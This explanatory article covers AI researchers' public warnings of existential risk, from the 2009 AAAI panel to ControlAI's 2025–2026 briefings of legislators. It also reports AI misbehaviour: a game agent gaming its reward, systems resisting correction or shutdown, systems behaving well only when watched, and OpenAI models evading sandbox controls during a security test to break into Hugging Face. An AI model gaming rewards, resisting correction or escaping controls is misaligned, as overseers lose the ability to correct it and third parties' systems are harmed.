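# Public Warnings of Existential Risk by AI Researchers and Their Effects on Policy

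## What researchers disclose and how a warning can reach a law

Researchers who publicly warn of existential risk from AI say, under their own names, that the technology could kill humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. Occasional warnings date back to the first decades of computing, but most AI researchers ignored or disputed them until the mid-2010s. Since 2023, some of the best-known people in the field, including heads of companies that build AI, have signed such warnings, and governments have debated how to respond.

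A researcher who holds this fear can keep quiet, raise it with colleagues or managers, brief officials in private, or speak publicly. Choosing when to speak is also hard, because proof that AI can end humanity may never arrive early enough to act on, while a warning based on weak evidence may frighten people over nothing and make the researcher less credible the next time. Researchers disagree about whether to state the fear plainly or use measured language that stays close to the evidence. Many critics would rather hear no more about extinction, because they think the subject distracts from damage AI already does or serves the companies that sell it.

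### The fear and its vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people survive under machines they can no longer overrule would count. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. Present harms are the damage AI already does or is close to doing, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, job loss and autonomous weapons. Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers state their p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The estimate expresses a belief and isn't based on a record of past catastrophes.

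The fear arises because developers train AI systems to do well on some measure, and the measure seldom captures everything they want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a system trained to collect points in a computer race, which learned to circle collecting them instead of racing to the finish. That failure is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a slightly wrong aim would have reason to resist correction, because nearly any aim is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and commands more resources. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that people control tigers by being smarter than they are, so a species that gives up its place as the smartest may give up control too. He added that people who build a hydroelectric dam over an anthill do not hate ants, which suggests that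 an AI system could harm people without hating them. Critics dispute every step of this argument. The Brookings commentary accepts most of the reasoning but still ranks the danger well below present harms.

### Forms of disclosure

The public warnings of 2014 and 2015 took several forms. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) lists an article by three physicists and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in April 2014, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in July, remarks by the entrepreneur Elon Musk in October, and a joint letter in January 2015. Other forms became prominent later. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, researchers have testified to legislators, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026.

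The form of a warning limits what a researcher can convey. A joint letter has to be acceptable to everyone who signs it, and a single-sentence statement wins wide agreement largely by leaving out reasons and remedies. A book has room for the whole argument, but few officials will finish it. Legislators can question a witness but not a letter, and in an interview someone else picks the headline. A researcher who resigns gives up a job to make the warning, which a statement alone does not require.

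The content of a researcher's statement matters more for policy. Musk's remark in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat expressed a worry and asked for little more than caution. The January 2015 letter proposed research in response, and a March 2023 letter proposed a pause. Other contributions debate whether the threat is real. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for instance, challenges recent versions of the argument that capable systems would seek power, and concludes that so much policy interest needs a stronger case behind it. An official can turn a proposal into a draft bill, but learns from a bare worry only that some experts are afraid. A debate about the threat mainly helps the official judge how much weight to give that fear.

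### Reassurance and mild wording, 2008 to 2020

For a long time, when AI researchers spoke publicly as a group about existential risk, they aimed to reassure people. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, many of them prominent, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

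In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, and about a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these questions suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and directing attention to shorter-term problems. The panel still favoured more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion. The panel had met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the association with the 1975 meeting but thought the circumstances differed, because the biologists had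 met amid a moratorium on a fast-moving technique, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

Nothing in the report suggests that the panel members were hiding their fears. Bart Selman, one of the chairs, recalled in a January 2015 talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings in those years had come from outside AI and that researchers found them too alarmist. Five years on, he said, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. On this account, the researchers kept quiet because they were not worried. Pueyo reads the panel less charitably, as a technocratic move, citing an AAAI document urging AI researchers to lead on the ethical and legal questions "(and not leave it to others!)". The two readings are compatible, because people can sincerely think a danger is remote and also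 want to keep the discussion among specialists.

Selman gave that talk at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. One session dealt openly with the intelligence explosion, with Bostrom and Musk among the speakers. The open letter released to the public was much milder. In *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January as a call for research on making AI robust and beneficial.

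The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions "potential pitfalls" but does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". Tegmark, the institute's president, had sought and found common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press was maligning their field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the danger of superintelligence since 2000, and Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who were sceptical of that danger.

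The signers attached a longer research agenda, whose second part covered the long-term danger. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the article version of that agenda, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argued that the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. To those inclined to call the chance negligible, they pointed out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction.

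The letter was mildly worded, but Tegmark complained that within a day media were describing it as "apocalyptic". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the text "pretty bloodless" and blamed the headlines on journalists who had not interviewed anyone involved. Selman told the magazine that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". The caution also made the letter's aims unclear to people who read it closely. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that staff at the American charity evaluator, a sympathetic funder, were uncertain whether the thousands of signers meant to support research on loss of control at all.

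By 2023 the same institute's tone had become much darker. Anthony Aguirre, who attended the 2015 conference and helped draft the later letter, said in Bloomberg Businessweek's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (2023) that part of the reason was that in 2015 there had been no "giant companies competing with one another".

In technical papers the silence lasted longer. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Their preface offers four possible reasons:

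1. Human survival involves so many present and future people that no single researcher can easily take it on as an objective.
2. Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do.
3. Most work that bears on survival also bears on smaller safety problems, and researchers find it easier to explain with the smaller ones. A paper on keeping control of a powerful system becomes a paper about self-driving cars.
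4. The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

These reasons are informed guesses by Critch and Krueger, who work in the field but did not survey anyone to check them. If the third reason is right, an outsider who counted explicit mentions of extinction in the literature would underestimate how many researchers had it in mind. Critch and Krueger also said they were not arguing that such a catastrophe was likely.

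They also treat poor discussion as a source of existential risk in its own right. They say people could learn to ignore the subject if there are too many false alarms or if one political camp captures it. But they cite research suggesting that climate scientists may systematically understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. They therefore want someone to track whether AI researchers feel able to give their honest views to one another and to the public.

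### From a warning to a law

A warning affects the law only through a series of steps, and it can stall at any of them:

1. Attention: journalists, the public and officials notice the warning.
2. Recognised problem: officials come to see the danger as something government ought to deal with.
3. Proposal: somebody drafts a measure that a legislature or agency could adopt.
4. Enactment: the measure passes.
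5. Enforcement: an authority makes the people it covers comply.

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 got plenty of attention but did not come close to a policy proposal. In a 2015 interview that Pueyo quotes, Russell said that, as far as he knew, there was no large movement for regulation inside or outside AI "because we don't know how to write such regulation". He explained that nuclear rules deal with objects and materials, while AI rules would have to cover a bewildering variety of software that nobody could yet describe.

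Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which an issue gets the attention of the public and officials, as distinct from what they decide about it. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews this research and stresses that many issues reach the agenda and go no further. He borrows the term "problem broker" for a person who gets others to see a condition as a public problem without offering a solution. Many researchers who warn about AI fit this description, so their success depends on someone else proposing a bill.

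John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how it becomes possible to pass a law, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis trace to his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three streams that usually run separately: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide and a law can pass, though most windows close before one does.

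The Overton window, a different idea with a similar name, is the range of positions that a politician can hold in public at a given time without serious political damage. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, developed it to answer prospective donors who asked why they should fund an organisation with no power to pass laws. He said that politicians can pass only what falls within a narrow set of ideas. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* adds that politicians are limited to what they believe they can support and still win re-election. A warning could therefore matter without leading to any bill, by making it safe for a senator to talk about human extinction. Such effects are real but hard to trace to a single letter or interview.

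American drug law offers a small example of a policy window, in which a scandal supplied the recognised problem and the political will for a proposal that already existed. Around 1960 Senator Estes Kefauver had a bill to tighten the regulation of medicines, but he later said it had been losing momentum. Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was reviewing an application to sell the sedative thalidomide, which Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved. Evidence that the drug caused severe birth defects emerged while the FDA was still reviewing it. In July 1962 Kefauver alerted the press. Americans then learned that the manufacturer had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials, and Congress passed the drug amendments on 10 October. The new law left out the price controls in Kefauver's original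 bill, according to an FDA history, but it required substantial evidence that a drug was safe and effective.

A crisis or accident does not always open a policy window. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland showing that this depends on how clear the causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Human extinction poses a greater difficulty because it can never itself prompt a law; only a warning or a lesser accident can. A 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, which Signé summarises, found that public discussion of AI on social media led attention in Congress when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics; extinction does not fit neatly into either category.

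### Testing whether a warning had influence

People readily credit a warning for a law that follows it. Four tests help to check this claim, and the thalidomide case shows why one of them is not enough.

Timing is the easiest test to apply. The attention or the proposal has to come after the warning, and reasonably soon. The vote came three months after Kefauver went to the press, which fits well with influence. But many other things happen in three months, so good timing is only weak evidence of influence, and the test is mainly useful for ruling claims out.

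Judging a warning's effect on a law also requires checking what was already under way. Kefauver's bill existed before the thalidomide scandal broke, so the more defensible claim is that the scandal revived the bill and changed what was in it. Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, an FDA retrospective, goes further and suggests that without Kelsey and two congressmen the legislation "may not have been proposed". For AI, the check means looking for drafts, consultations and budgets that predate a letter.

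Participants can report things a timeline doesn't show, such as which conversation changed a minister's mind. Their accounts are not fully reliable, because campaigners have reason to exaggerate their effect and officials like to appear responsive to scientists. Even the report that Kefauver's bill was losing momentum comes from Kefauver. An account is more credible when it runs against the speaker's interest, or when people on opposite sides tell the same story.

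The last test is to look at comparable warnings that had no effect, which are easy to forget. AI has had many. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of catastrophic outcomes in 1961, the statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence, with deep pessimism, in 1993. Stephen Hawking put his name to the 2014 article. None of these warnings led to a statute. If a later warning with much the same content did better, part of the reason is whatever had changed in between, whether the signers, the capabilities of the systems or the existence of a bill.

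## The case for stating the fear plainly

Many people who fear superintelligence say less about it in public than in private. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, urged them to say what they believe "loudly and often", perhaps especially if they work in policy. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, made the same demand more harshly in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau addressed it to employees of the frontier laboratories in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025). In 2020, David Krueger wanted someone to track whether AI researchers felt able to speak honestly. He later testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact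 Report* (2026), Andrea Miotti lists Krueger among the witnesses and credits the hearings to ControlAI, the non-profit Miotti directs to campaign against the development of superintelligence.

Soares mainly argues that plain speech works, whereas Leahy and Alfour think researchers would have a duty to speak plainly to the public even if it didn't.

### What counts as plain

In the discussion below his essay, Soares offered sample sentences of both kinds. He approves of these:

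- The race towards superintelligence is "ridiculously risky" and humanity shouldn't be running it.
- The risk isn't tiny, and on the speaker's own model "this is your most likely cause of death".
- Nobody should be racing, and ideally every AI company would shut down, but the speaker is building superintelligence anyway in the belief that the next person would do it worse.

He rejects these, when they come from someone who thinks superintelligence is a substantial danger:

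- Everyone can agree that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons.
- Even a very small chance of catastrophe deserves attention, because the consequences would be so large.
- In unlikely but extreme cases AI companies put civilisation at risk, and they should be responsible for managing those "tail risks".

A biologist whose main worry is bioweapons can say the first rejected sentence in good faith. Soares objects when people say it because they think their real fear will be poorly received. Nobody can therefore identify an evasive sentence from its wording alone, since the evasion depends on what the speaker privately believes.

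Soares's test is whether the speaker has named the key issue and conveyed how bad they think it is. Speakers can do this politely, and he does not ask them to frighten people as much as they can. A researcher can tell a senator that the senator needn't agree, offer to explain the evidence another time, and meanwhile work with the senator on shared goals. People who expect humanity to change course still have to say that it is currently heading for disaster. One commenter noticed that the sentences Soares approves all express only the speaker's own view, which leaves listeners free to disagree, while the ones he rejects press listeners to agree.

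### A duty to people at risk

The moral argument has four steps:

1. Companies that build advanced AI impose a risk on everyone, including people who never accepted it.
2. Most of those people cannot judge the danger for themselves and depend on what experts tell them.
3. An expert who fears extinction but talks only about smaller problems leaves them with a false idea of the danger.
4. They cannot protect themselves, or ask a government to, against a danger they have not heard about, so the expert owes them the belief itself.

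Leahy and Alfour take the third step furthest. They argue that hiding a belief in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the intention. They had in mind people who wanted an immediate stop to all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans in all areas. These people thought a stop was infeasible, so they publicly backed responsible scaling policies instead, under which a company commits to safety measures as its models become more capable. The essay singles out Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had promoted such policies, for "the loudest silence".

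Leahy and Alfour also say that people should be honest even if honesty seemed to raise the chance of doom. This is hard to accept because the people to whom researchers owe the truth are the people who would die. Leahy and Alfour soften the point by predicting that honesty will help in the end, because although speakers suffer personally at first, a community that states its aim openly can coordinate on it.

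The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying", which most people reserve for false statements. It also denied that backing a second-best policy is dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. In the LessWrong comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that slower development would lower the risk, usually adding that it would be costly and politically difficult. A colleague of his complained that once people accuse each other of bad faith, they can no longer take each other's words at face value. *On Lies and Liars*, written later by one of the same two authors, rejects the defence that lies of omission are not lies.

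It can be hard to tell when an answer hides a belief. At a Senate hearing, a senator asked witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI and when to worry about them, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, answered that he didn't know. One commenter had written that people lie if, when asked directly about an AI takeover, they make the risk sound lower than they privately think it is. Another replied that Matheny's answer seemed to be a lie by that standard, but did not much agree with the standard. In the argument that followed, one person thought Matheny was expressing honest doubt about timing, and another said he had avoided the question, which hides a view without lying about it. The duty to state a fear plainly looks strongest when someone asks directly, or when an expert deliberately substitutes a smaller worry for a larger one. It is weaker as a general obligation to volunteer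 everything.

The case for speaking plainly is also weaker for remedies than for dangers. Leahy and Alfour wanted people to say both that AI might kill everyone and that development should stop. One commenter accepted only the first demand, arguing that climate scientists had helped by saying the risk was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. The public depends on AI researchers much more to describe the technology than to choose among policies, because economists, lawyers and voters know things relevant to that choice that AI researchers don't.

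### Common knowledge

A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Without it, many people can hold a view while each thinks they are nearly alone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction. The centre explained that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it hoped the statement would open up discussion and "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share that concern.

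Suppose that 60 of the 100 researchers in a field privately fear extinction, but only five say so in public. Each of the other 55 would speak too if at least 20 others were doing so, because a smaller group would look eccentric. They hear only five people, conclude that the fear is rare, and keep quiet, so the number stays at five. An anonymous survey would only partly help. Researchers might learn from it that 60 of them share the fear, but each would still have to guess whether the others had seen the result and were now ready to speak.

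A joint statement avoids the problem if the organiser collects names in confidence and promises to publish only with 21 or more. Signing is then safe, because no name appears without the 20 others that each signer wanted. All 60 researchers can sign, and a minister's adviser who used to find five worried researchers would then find 60, although nobody has changed their mind.

The result depends on 60 researchers sharing the fear. If only 15 had shared it, the organiser would never have reached 21 names, and the impression that the fear was rare would have been correct. A successful statement also shows outsiders only what researchers believe, and all 60 could be wrong.

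It is uncertain whether the laboratories contain such a hidden majority. Bagiński and Buteau say that many safety-minded employees think the race unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on AGI, but they do not say how many. In the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that many laboratory safety staff truly disagree with a shutdown. Even if half of them called for one, outsiders would see a divided group. Two other commenters, one of them an OpenAI employee, opposed a pause or ban on AGI, though one of the two defended the right of OpenAI staff to call for one. Silence from the rest is hard to interpret because the companies influence what employees publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the firm's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications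 and legal staff.

### Why a mild proposal can look suspicious

Listeners judge a warning partly by what the speaker asks for. If a campaigner sincerely warns that everyone may die but asks only that companies file an annual report, a legislator may notice the mismatch and conclude that the campaigner doesn't believe the warning or wants something else. In AI, an obvious suspicion is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. Soares calls such proposals "fishy" and says people can often tell.

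Soares developed the argument while discussing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, with a friend. They disagreed over how its drafters had presented it. Soares points to Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance, a Republican who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. He takes this to show that neither had understood the danger as one of extinction. But both might have opposed a blunter bill for the same reasons, and Soares concedes that the episode fitted his friend's view as well as his own.

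His better evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest suggested that future AI systems might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries about AI systems improving themselves and superintelligence killing everyone, perhaps starting within three years. The official already shared the fear that the guests had toned down. One commenter objected that the story shows which beliefs officials are receptive to, but is little evidence of how to express them.

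Soares sees a further problem when the same campaigner returns the following year to say that humanity is on course to die. An official who has heard only about bioweapons may well feel misled. This is a good argument against hiding the larger fear, but a much weaker one against modest bills. A campaigner can avoid misleading the official by saying, "I think this technology could kill everyone, and this reporting rule is the most I think you can pass."

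### A few voices inside a laboratory

The fourth argument is that speaking plainly can make colleagues feel free to do the same. Suppose the same 60 researchers differ in how many others must speak before they will. Five will speak whatever happens, ten more will speak once five have, another 15 once 15 have, and the last 30 once 30 have. The first five bring in ten, which makes 15, and so on until all 60 have spoken. If only four are willing to go first, nobody follows them. One person can therefore decide the outcome, and a well-known person may have as much influence as several others.

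Soares thought that even 12 respected people inside one laboratory could change what their colleagues can say, and perhaps in time what the head of the company can say. Bagiński and Buteau want the wider community to praise employees who join a laboratory and openly criticise the race, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay silent. They argue that the silence of sincere employees gives an alibi to people who joined for other reasons. They also want employees with influence to press the company to let staff speak without retaliation and, if they fail, to say so publicly.

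The DeepMind researcher was unconvinced. Geoffrey Hinton had already spoken, and the researcher would be surprised if more than 50 of the thousands of laboratory employees joined him. Outsiders would probably ignore a public statement by a little-known employee, the researcher thought, and if they did notice it, annoyed managers might listen less to that employee about safety. An internal memo seemed more promising. Soares agreed that, for people without a public profile, earnest efforts inside the company are probably even better. An employee who works on making Anthropic's models more capable said much the same from experience. This employee called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless", thought a moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement, and had faced few social consequences for saying so inside the company.

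They still disagreed about podcasts and interviews. Soares thinks that a safety researcher who discusses technical work cheerfully, and never mentions wishing the whole race would stop, leaves listeners believing that scientists have the situation under control. The DeepMind researcher admitted that people who watched a recent interview might draw wrong conclusions from it, and considered that a real drawback, but one worth accepting for influence inside the company.

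### How listeners may react

Soares advises people to share their concerns as though they were obvious and sensible. A commenter who has also spoken in public about AI risk thought this would often backfire, because people are more comfortable with a speaker who understands what they already believe. If a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and they find it harder to say that the claim isn't obvious to them. The commenter instead signals which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI will matter enormously, and which are harder, such as that an AI system might try to seize resources from people. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find a claim obvious. He had meant that people who are sure the AI race is reckless sound hesitant to officials when they get lost in arguments over whether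 the chance of doom is 25% or 90%.

That answer doesn't work for everyone whose estimate is 25%. Another commenter said that someone with that estimate can't honestly just announce that the race "should stop", because there are many ways to stop it and some would make things worse. The commenter compared this to the Iranian left, which confidently called for the end of the Shah's regime but couldn't control what replaced it.

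Warnings of the form "the chance is small, but the stakes are huge" face a different objection, which is that people hear such claims all the time and learn to ignore them. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance the stranger is telling the truth seems to justify paying. Most people sensibly refuse, and they may respond the same way to a warning that resembles such an offer. Stuart Russell and his co-authors ran some risk of this with their 2016 home-insurance argument, though they were asking for a modest research budget, not an end to development.

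Soares and his critics largely agree on this point. He thinks people who believe the danger is substantial do harm when they fall back on the small-chance argument. But he also wrote that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the chance is small, and other commenters corrected him. One recalled that Quintin Pope, a critic of the standard arguments for AI danger, had put the chance at about 1%. Someone with Pope's estimate who still wants precautions can honestly argue only that the chance is small and the stakes are high.

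### Endorsements for a blunt book

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky followed the advice themselves in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, whose title states their conclusion about superintelligence. About three months before publication, Soares reported that readers of advance copies had responded far better than he expected. They had asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. The response rate was also high among people they could reach only through distant acquaintances, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry.

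Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Celebrities whom the authors emailed without an introduction seldom answered. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately. Most people who work in AI, whose views matter most to the four arguments, also declined. The authors lost track of whom they had asked, so nobody can calculate an overall rate. An endorsement is also a favour to an author, and some of these readers may have meant only that people should discuss the subject. Soares also had an interest in the book's success, since he uses the essay to ask readers to preorder it.

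The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people in Washington could say, but added that success in 2025 wouldn't show that the same approach would have worked in 2023. Another commenter credited the change in Washington almost entirely to more capable AI. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and that demonstrations of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown contributed at least as much to the change as new capabilities did.

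When he wrote the essay, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised the book would praise it publicly. Members have since become more willing to talk about the danger itself. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress whose public statements take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The AI model Claude did the first grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. The count cannot show how much of the change came from blunt speech rather than from other events in those 17 months.

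### ControlAI's briefings of legislators

ControlAI has provided the most systematic evidence. Starting in late 2024 with no contacts in the British Parliament, its staff wrote to members, explained the risk in meetings of about 45 minutes, and asked them to sign a public statement. Members and staffers who saw the text early on warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the legislators had signed by mid-May 2025. She counts signatures because British legislators are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time.

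By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to legislators in person and 14 to staff alone, and the statement had more than 100 supporters. Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes growth much like the staggered example above. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, briefing by briefing, and then supporters began to introduce their colleagues.

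The total reached 125 on 5 May 2026, including 93 members of the Commons and Lords and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza and a co-author (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, put the success rate at about 48.5% of legislators who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI. The rate leaves out people who signed without a meeting, so it doesn't follow from dividing 125 by the 160 or more meetings. They also compared the campaign with eight others:

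| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | 16 months |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | about 12 months |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | about 5.5 years |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

The table gives three of the eight. The campaigns asked for different things. Most of the Big Ask's supporters only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion, but the campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. The comparison also isn't independent, because both authors belong to a volunteer group that ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

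Legislators who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Other things also changed during the campaign. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Thousands of constituents also wrote to their representatives through ControlAI's website, though lgonza and the co-author credit those emails with only five to ten signatures. The campaign also has ties to the people whose advice it seems to confirm. Miotti was working at Leahy and Alfour's company when they published their essay, and Buteau now runs ControlAI's work in Canada. Buteau (2026), writing as Ishual in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports briefing more than 135 legislators there, while over 40 publicly support a similar statement.

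The British statement is also milder than anything on Soares's approved list. Its first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It calls superintelligence a threat to security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A legislator can therefore sign it without personally predicting extinction. García Martínez advises campaigners not to open with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because listeners will ask how, and a policy adviser lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She instead shows listeners the list of people who signed the 2023 statement. The briefings are good evidence that the word "extinction" does not scare legislators off, but they support the argument about common knowledge better than the argument for personal bluntness.

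After legislators had signed the first statement, ControlAI drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

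## The case for measured warnings and against alarm

Some people who fear superintelligence, and many who fear lesser disasters from AI, think a blunt warning can do harm even when it is true. They would rather explain the danger at length, tie it to something an official can do this year, or raise it in private. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for explaining at length in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January 2023 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He was very worried that AI systems might defeat humanity, and would by default have slowed everything down if that were possible. But he thought that shouting "AI development should be illegal!" could backfire, if only because listeners would find the whole subject annoying.

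Karnofsky worried mainly that listeners would take in only half of the message that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it carelessly endangers everyone, including the builders. People won't care about the danger until they accept the power, and the power is easier to understand. They may therefore accept only that half, and rush to make sure the right country or company builds AI first. He wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, but he gave no examples, so readers can't check the claim. He worried most about national security officials.

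Karnofsky, like Soares, disliked vague warnings. He thought it wasn't enough to get people to agree that "AI systems could harm society", because people who understand the danger poorly may dismiss it too early. If AI systems misbehave and developers train the misbehaviour away, such people will think the problem is solved, although the systems may only have learned to behave well when someone could catch them. He wanted audiences to understand the danger well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. Repeated conversations with people who already know the speaker suit that aim better than what he called "viral blasts".

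ControlAI's 45-minute briefings come fairly close to this standard, even though they end with a request to sign a statement about extinction. Karnofsky and Soares therefore disagree less about candour than about how much explanation a candid statement needs. Following Cold Takes' advice is slow, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

### Dangers that officials can act on

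Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), written two days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he calls instead for a debate about AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and about biological risks. He thinks it would be harmful to dismiss these dangers because they haven't happened yet. He also complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

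Lambert believed that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of laboratory employees held similar views, but he disagreed with their forecast. Many of them expect an intelligence explosion that people could not monitor. Lambert expects a smaller gain from using AI to improve AI, because people still limit how fast a company can build models and allocate its resources, and because current systems remain weak at intuition and creativity. His advice follows from this expectation of smaller gains. A researcher who expects an intelligence explosion but talks only about cyberattacks would be doing what Soares calls evasion.

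Security specialists have a more practical reason for shifting attention away from extinction. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who said that such events had "generally been security incidents". Dinaburg acknowledged that alignment, the problem of matching an AI system's behaviour and aims to what people want, looks much harder than his own work. But if the immediate risk is that AI agents access systems they shouldn't, he thought better security might be a more attainable place to start. Officials can require and inspect security measures without taking a view on extinction.

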